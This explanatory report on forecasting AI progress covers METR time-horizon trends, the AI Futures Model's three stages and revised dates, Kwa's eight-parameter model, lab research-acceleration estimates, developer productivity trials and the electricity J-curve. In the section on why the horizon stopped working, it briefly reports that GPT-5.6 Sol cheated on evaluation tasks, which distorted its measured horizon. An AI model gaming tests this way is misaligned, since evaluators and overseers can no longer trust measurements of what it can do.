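METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread these numbers. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The professionals are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17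 minutes, for example, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters care most about the trend. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or 3.6x a year. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days, or about 17x a year. Some of this speed-up came from METR's new task set. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

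### Why the horizon stopped working as a gate

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, a rise that covered more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. But the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have been barely above the starting point or already past her year-end forecast.

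The estimates had also become sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. Leaving out the published tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. The treatment of cheating made an even larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

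The estimated growth rate has been more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could still shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would raise or lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, so forecasters can know the growth rate fairly well even if they are unsure of the current time horizon.

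Even the speed is hard to interpret, because equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier increase between GPT-4, whose time horizon was under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was an hour.

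METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to The Information's account of the results, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

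The longer tasks reduce the shortage at the top of the scale, but most of them still have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

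Forecasters have used horizons ranging from months to years of human work as the threshold for full automation of coding, and better measurement wouldn't settle which is right. The table starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, roughly that of Opus 4.6 in early 2026, on the assumption that the first doubling takes four months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Months to one working year | Months to three working years |
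|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 | 29 |
| The same time as the last | 44 | 50 |
| 10% more time than the last | 74 | 92 |

The shape of the trend matters far more here than the chosen threshold. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An AI that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, doublings have to speed up at some point, though nobody knows when. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the setting for this speed-up can move the predicted date for automating coding from 2028 to 2049.

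### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this model in December 2025. It follows a leading lab through three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. Human engineers and AI agents together supply coding labour, which the lab combines with computing power to run experiments. As effective compute grows, agents can do a larger share of coding tasks. The stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

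At that point, people still choose which experiments to run and decide what the results mean. The forecasters call this skill research taste. A lab with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments, so taste multiplies the value of both labour and compute. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

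The third stage is self-improvement. AIs that do research find better algorithms, which produce AIs that are better at research. Progress speeds up if the AIs' research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and slows down otherwise. The main milestone in this stage is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

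Automation begins to speed up further automation before the first stage ends. As more coding is automated, the lab can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms increase effective compute, which allows more coding to be automated. The lab needs compute both to train models and to run experiments. Because labour and compute can only partly replace each other, the supply of chips still limits experiments, and coding ten times faster doesn't make research ten times faster.

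### How the authors' dates moved

Several members of the project had earlier written *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents speed up AI research enough in 2027 to set off an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

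The year 2027 was earlier than the authors' central estimate, though readers often mistook it for that estimate. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. The group's timelines model gave December 2028, and Lifland added time for possible mistakes in the model.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
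|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland's forecast date moved about two years later between *AI 2027* and December 2025, even though the later forecast was for an easier milestone. The group had also replaced its model, so we can't attribute the shift to evidence alone.

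AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the new evidence and new judgements behind the April change. The evidence was that newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024, and that coding agents had become much more useful. Anthropic's Claude Code, one such agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Part of the reduction came from METR's new task set, which changed the measured trend even though the models were the same. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

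If doublings are steady, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the path from one hour to one working year by about 16 months. The update mentions no change in Lifland's requirement, yet his date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's. The change in estimated doubling time therefore probably mattered more than the change in requirement.

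The group also checks its forecasts by comparing events with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%. In the scenario, takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 75%, after 28 months, in August 2027.

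This method gives everything the same weight, though some things may matter much more than others. Company revenue kept up with the scenario much better than the speed-up of AI research did, partly because the authors later decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the scenario's start. That speed-up drives the scenario's takeoff, so the average may make the scenario look closer to on track than it was.

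### Uplift and revenue as anchors

Until August, the group relied on time horizons alone to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

An uplift of 1x means no benefit, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

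months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2x now, that 20x is needed, and that the doubling time is 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The next table varies the two inputs that come from present-day data.

| Doubling time | Uplift now 1.2x | Uplift now 2x | Uplift now 4x |
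|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 33 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| 8 months | 53 months | 34 months | 21 months |

The two outer columns are close to real estimates. A METR trial found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered an underestimate, while Anthropic employees reported an average of 4x in April. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between the two estimates.

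Kokotajlo's doubling time is also a compromise. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 had grown 12-fold, doubling every two months. He lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's usual trend, and then to 5 months because colleagues he trusted thought growth was slower.

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report three times the true gain, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still right. The doubling time is also wrong if their enthusiasm has grown, which a survey can't distinguish from growing uplift.

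The main advantage of uplift is that it has a clearer endpoint. Kokotajlo's 20x is a guess, and the full model gives 32x, but using the higher figure adds only 3.5 months to the forecast. Endpoints from 10x to 50x give forecasts of 16 to 28 months. Time horizons have no comparable range of endpoints that most forecasters would accept.

The third anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in August the authors assumed the index was rising 15 points a year. They extend this relation to the revenue they would expect when an Automated Coder arrives. If that revenue were 20 times today's, reaching it would take 1.3 years at 10x growth a year, or 1.5 to 1.9 years at the 5x to 7x they expect.

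Outsiders can observe revenue more easily than uplift, but revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to coding ability. For example, a company can move chips from research to customers, or raise its margins.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave about the same date, since he had picked the inputs without calculating the results. Their agreement makes an arithmetic fluke somewhat less likely. But they all feed into the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake in that projection would shift all three dates together.

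### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's Thomas Kwa built a version with eight to see which conclusions would survive, and presented it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It treats coding and research judgement as one kind of work and uses three equations:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

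f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute and R is research output. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1 − f because researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, as in GATE when workers can change jobs. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.

The exponent β in the first equation corresponds to φ in GATE, not to the β in METR's success curve. When S grows tenfold, the lab needs 10^β times as much research output to keep progress at the same rate. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, so the lab needs between 2 and 10 times as much.

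In the third equation, v describes how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Kwa considers values of 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 plausible. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 4.5 times at the low end of that range and 67 times at the high end.

These two inputs, β and 1/v, affect the date most. In Kwa's model, compute is growing 2.6x a year and efficiency 5x at the start of 2026, for a combined 13x. If that combined rate continued from 37.5% automation, the middle of his starting range, AI could do 99% of tasks by about the start of 2029 if 1/v is 1.5, late 2031 if it is 2.85, and 2034 if it is 4.2.

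In Kwa's full model, automation speeds up research, while harder problems and slower compute growth after 2029 hold it back. The median date for 99% automation is 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and the end of 2032). The model gives a date after 2036 only if both β and 1/v are high. A β of 0.9 alone gives 2034.

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions to avoid early dates: capability never grows faster than the trend in effective compute implies, automation approaches 100% without reaching it, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for missing work on the others. Kwa also assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour, which isn't possible in the AI Futures Model. This assumption favours earlier dates.

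Kwa's model looks very different from the August uplift calculation but has almost the same core. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, uplift is 1 / (1 − f), and the third equation can be rearranged to:

uplift − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

So uplift minus 1 grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, as Kokotajlo assumed. If effective compute grows 13x a year, uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months when 1/v is 1.5, every 9 months when it is 2.85, and every 14 months when it is 4.2. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of Kwa's range.

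The endpoints also differ. A 20x uplift corresponds to 95% automation, while a 100x uplift corresponds to 99% and takes 2.4 more doublings. These two choices account for most of the gap between 2028 and 2032. Kwa also counts all AI research work, not just coding, which is a reason to expect slower automation.

Testing the model on past data isn't feasible because labs had automated very little of this work before 2025. Kwa calls the parameter ranges educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact year, but he thinks any reasonable model of this kind will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is plausible for models that convert effective compute into automation along this curve, but real research tasks may not follow it. Measurements inside AI companies offer the first evidence on whether they do.

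### A faster pace at Anthropic

In November METR published an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, Anthropic's score on a combined set of benchmarks had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR put the speed-up at 1.9x, with a 95% range of 1.5x to 2.8x. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x.

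METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive in the group.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore moved their dates sharply earlier. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

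This time new evidence caused most of the change. The new forecast used the August model and its inputs but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026 made the dates later, because it implied slower growth in between. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

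This filtering puts a lot of weight on simulations that were very unlikely under the model. When a model does this badly on a three-month forecast, its structure may be wrong, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for such faults but reached no firm conclusion.

The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks are also biased towards tasks with checkable answers, as benchmarks usually are.

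A 1.7x speed-up in overall progress also implies a much larger increase in labour. With middle values in Kwa's model, α is about 0.21, so raising research output 1.7-fold through labour alone takes about 12 times as much labour. With α at the top of his range, it takes 4 to 5 times as much.

Anthropic's employees reported a 4x uplift in April, and the figure may have risen a good deal by November. METR's estimate is consistent with those surveys if uplift has kept growing quickly or labour matters more than Kwa assumed. Otherwise, either the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks or AI helps in ways that hours of labour don't measure, such as choosing better experiments.

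### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a measure closer to everyday work. It estimates how often agents given research tasks by staff finished them unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The average success rate obscures large differences between tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needs both, writing that code is the bottleneck.

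A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of around two or three hours for this work. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a 40-hour work week, well over ten times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

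The gap has several causes. METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are self-contained, whereas a real request may depend on an earlier conversation. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate progress. They may also hold back tasks that they expect agents to fail, in which case the rate would overstate how well agents do on research work as a whole.

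Naam is right that a horizon from METR's tasks doesn't transfer directly to a lab's own work. This is a strong objection to using a particular horizon as a threshold, but a weaker objection to forecasts of rapid growth. OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. On METR's curve, that rise implies a horizon almost six times as long if the slope is 0.6, and nearly three times as long even if the slope is 1. The horizon would then be doubling every three to five months, close to METR's own trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October, so the result depends on the success rate and period chosen.

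In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That is compatible with finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, because the intern may have help and the October figure counts only work done without it. But allowing help makes the intern a loose standard, since an Automated Coder would have to work without the human direction that the intern's definition allows.

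### Work that can't be divided

Most of these forecasts treat extra AI labour as extra researchers, but adding researchers helps only if they can divide the work among themselves. The economist Philip Trammell argues that research which can't be divided this way delays the acceleration.

For example, suppose a project takes one team 12 months, and 4 of those months consist of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Ten teams could share the other 8 months of work and finish in 4.8 months. A thousand teams would still need 4 months. Running more copies of an AI has the same effect as adding teams, so it can't make this project more than three times as fast. For a larger speedup, the AI has to complete each dependent step faster than people do.

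AI can write code faster than people, which shortens some of these steps, but others depend on chips. To learn whether a method works in a large training run, a researcher has to wait for the run to finish, and the result may determine the next experiment.

Kwa's model includes a rough version of this limit. With α at 0.21, ten times as much labour yields only 1.6 times as much research output. Compute matters more. With the middle values, compute grows 2.6x a year, which nearly doubles research output annually, whereas raising automation from 37.5% to 99% multiplies output by only 2.4 in total. Labour's share in research therefore has little effect on the date Kwa forecasts.

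The AI Futures Project made a related change in August. In its earlier model, a better algorithm improved the lab's AI immediately, but the revised model includes the training run needed to use the algorithm. This made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that the model still left out other steps that have to happen in order, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

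## Experiments linking better models to faster work

To find out how much faster people work with a better model, researchers have to give different models to similar people and time them. Many experiments have compared workers with and without AI, but very few have used enough models to relate the results to training compute.

### Translators with 13 models

The method comes from Ali Merali, an economist at Yale. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, to measure skill, and then five more either without AI or with one of 13 models, assigned at random. Each text took about ten minutes. Translators earned $10, plus $2 for every text that professional graders scored at least 6 out of 7.

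Access to any AI model reduced the average time from 10 minutes to just under 7. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. Earnings per minute, which reflect speed and quality, rose by 19 cents for each tenfold increase, or 16.1% of the $1.18 average. If training compute grows 5x a year, earnings per minute would rise by about 11% a year.

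Merali assigned translators to models at random, which kept the best translators from ending up with the largest models, but couldn't randomise which models had more compute. The larger models were probably newer on average, with better data and methods, so the 16.1% may partly reflect algorithmic progress.

The effect also differed greatly between workers. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median without AI, but by only 4.9% for the faster half.

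### Consultants, analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, extended the method to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did one of three tasks for their profession, such as revising an investment report, analysing a statistical test or building a project timetable. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants again had either no AI or one of 13 models, and earned $15, or $30 if their work scored at least 5 out of 7.

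Merali calls a task agentic if it requires several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The other tasks consist of analysis and writing.

| Comparison | Change | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, any AI against none | −6% | No |
| Time, each year of newer models | −8% | Yes |
| Same, analysis and writing only | −10.7% | Yes |
| Same, agentic tasks only | −4.8% | No |
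| Time, tenfold training compute | −6% | No |
| Grade of AI-assisted analysis and writing, tenfold compute | None | No |
| Grade of the AI's own answer, tenfold compute | +0.5 points | Yes |

The compute estimate matters most for forecasting, but it is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from 16% less time to 6% more.

Merali nevertheless uses this estimate to split the yearly gain. Training compute grew about 6x a year across the models, which at 6% per tenfold increase gives a gain of 4.8% a year. The remaining 3.5% of the 8.3% total comes from better algorithms and everything else. Merali reports the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithmic progress, but given the range above, compute's share could be anywhere from below zero to more than 100%.

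The two estimates also cover different people. For the yearly trend, Merali included participants without AI and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022. Any advantage of having AI at all therefore makes the trend look steeper. The compute estimate covers only AI users, so subtracting it from the yearly trend doesn't isolate algorithmic progress.

AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on agentic tasks, a difference that chance would rarely produce. There is much weaker evidence that newer models are improving agentic work more slowly than analysis and writing. After Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the time taken fell by about 10% a year on both kinds of task. Participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so the results are a poor guide to agents that can operate a spreadsheet themselves.

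The paper's best-known figure is an 81% rise in base earnings per minute from having any AI, even though average time fell by only 6%. One reason for the gap is that the fastest workers count heavily in an average of earnings per minute. Someone who finishes in 5 minutes earns $3 a minute, while someone who takes 30 earns 50 cents. Another is that the 81% is relative to a baseline of 69 cents, which comes from a regression that adjusts for profession and task. The control group's plain average was 98 cents, and having AI added 49 cents, or 50%. A forecaster could therefore use the same experiment to put the benefit of AI at 6%, 50% or 81%.

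On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of how good their model was, even though the best models scored above 6 working alone. People with the best models would have earned more by submitting the AI's answer unchanged. They may have made good answers worse by editing them, or given the model less of the task than Merali did when testing it alone.

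*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theory of how workers can fail to benefit fully from a better model. In the theory, workers divide limited effort among projects according to how good they think the AI is. Workers who underrate it spend too long on each project, so a larger model helps them less than it could. Workers who overrate it check its work too little, and over some range a larger model lowers their total output. No data support the theory yet, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's higher score will make its users more productive.

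### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR's trials have the advantage of using real work, but they compare work with and without AI, so they can't show how the effect changes with compute. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and the researchers then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into several.

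Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% range: 2% to 39%). Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code, and they knew them very well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

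METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty range was 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

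Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all ten would show a 25% time saving. If the developer keeps three of the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 14%.

Timing the work has also become harder because some developers do something else while an agent runs. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but can't tell from the trial by how much. METR could give developers fixed tasks or pay them more for short, intensive trials. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but would make the trial somewhat less realistic than the first.

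### What users believe they gained

Before the 2025 trial, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect on their speed.

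Users now report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work 3x as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

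Subtracting the 39-point error of 2025 wouldn't reliably correct these answers, because that error came from 16 people using older tools and METR knew of no other study that had compared the same people's beliefs with their measured times.

Even someone who estimates time perfectly can overstate the benefit of AI. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time per code change, so the same split of the day produces four documents and eight changes. The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The true gain in value lies between the two, provided the engineer divides the time sensibly. If code changes used to take five hours each and AI makes them five times as fast, the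 two figures become 67% and 200%.

People also do some work only because AI has made it easy. METR calls these jobs "Cadillac tasks", and they seem to be common. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) describes a survey of 74 engineers, in which 31% said that the main value of coding agents was speed on their usual tasks, 30% named work in unfamiliar code or technologies, and 24% named exploration and a wider choice of things to try. An engineer who builds a dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days may truthfully report a huge speed-up, even though nobody needed the dashboard much.

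### Short tasks with a person in the loop

The experiments share several limits, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. Merali's tasks took minutes and came with complete instructions, so the results leave out the time people spend agreeing on what to do. Graders scored the finished work, but nobody had to use it. These conditions probably make AI look more useful than it is in a normal job.

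Keeping a person in the loop has the opposite effect. Suppose a person spends 20 of a task's 26 minutes reading the instructions, deciding what to ask for and checking the answer. Even an instant, perfect model could save only 6 minutes, or 23%, until the person trusts it enough to stop checking. This helps explain why the time horizons METR measures grew many times over in a year while workers became only 8% quicker. A longer horizon mainly allows an agent to take over a whole project, and Merali's experiments couldn't capture that effect.

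The models tested in these experiments are also out of date. Merali's second paper appeared in December 2025, and METR's later trial tested tools from the second half of that year. The yearly trend may not continue with agents that work alone for days, so Merali's ten-year extrapolation is risky.

### From a faster task to a firm's output

Suppose a software firm's programmers finish 100 features a month in 1,000 hours of work. They spend 400 of those hours writing code and the rest on planning, testing and meetings. AI then lets them write 30% more code an hour. The code for 100 features now takes 308 hours, so the whole job takes 908 hours, and in 1,000 hours the programmers can finish 110 features. If the firm's reviewers can check only 105 a month, it releases 105, so a 30% gain in coding speed raises the firm's output by 5%. If customers want only 100 features, output doesn't rise, though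 the firm may save on wages.

The firm could do better by changing how it works. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that if a task takes a share s of working time and AI makes it β times as fast, total output rises by a factor between these limits:

1 / (1 − s + s/β) and β

The lower limit applies when every product needs the same mix of tasks, and the upper limit applies when more of the faster task can fully replace the others. For the programmers, with s at 0.4 and β at 1.3, the gain lies between 10% and 30%. The gain would approach 30% only if extra code could make up for less planning and testing.

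The same reasoning applies inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that coding and other work can partly replace each other. A researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5x, because AI may write longer code than people do and some of the extra code is barely useful. Research also needs computing power, so under one formula Kwa cites, a 2.8x gain in researchers' output speeds up AI progress by less than 1.8x.

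*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output kept rising as they gained experience. The company came close to its goal in the tenth month.

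The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality hadn't visibly suffered. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, and they chose a favourable case, a company that put no limit on its developers' AI use. They also measured output in pull requests rather than sales or finished products. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research in which the gains from AI coding tools were smaller for projects and releases than for individual code changes.

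An experiment that randomises whole firms can avoid some of these problems. Buteau summarises a field experiment that Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran with 515 startups. According to the summary, they found that firms gained when their teams learned where to reorganise work around AI, and that access to the tools alone was not enough.

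## From capable systems to change across the economy

A firm that reorganises its work around AI may gain within months, but a country's economic statistics change only after many firms have done the same. Economists have studied such delays, and many arguments about how long AI will take to change the economy draw on how American factories adopted electricity.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

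The economic historian Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about 5 percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the rise to the motors.

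In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that usually meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had good reason to wait.

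Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a theory of how this kind of delay affects productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021, first circulated in 2018). To benefit from a new technology, firms have to invest in training and new procedures. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input, but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work. Measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign later lets all 100 workers make 115 units a year, measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

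The three economists calculated that counting this hidden investment for computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Under the theory, weak early results are also hard to interpret, because a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same at first as one that is still in the dip.

Heavy spending on AI doesn't show which of these is happening. The Federal Reserve (2026) observes that investment in general-purpose technologies, which spread through most industries and keep improving, is typically high before productivity gains can be measured. But the AI boom is largely spending on chips and data centers, which statisticians do count as investment. The J-curve depends on how much AI companies' customers spend on changing their own work, which is much harder to observe.

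### What holds up a capable system

Redesigning work is only one source of delay. Another is the cost of mistakes. A firm can leave AI unsupervised only if the mistakes cost less than the AI saves:

tolerable extra error rate = saving per task / cost of an error

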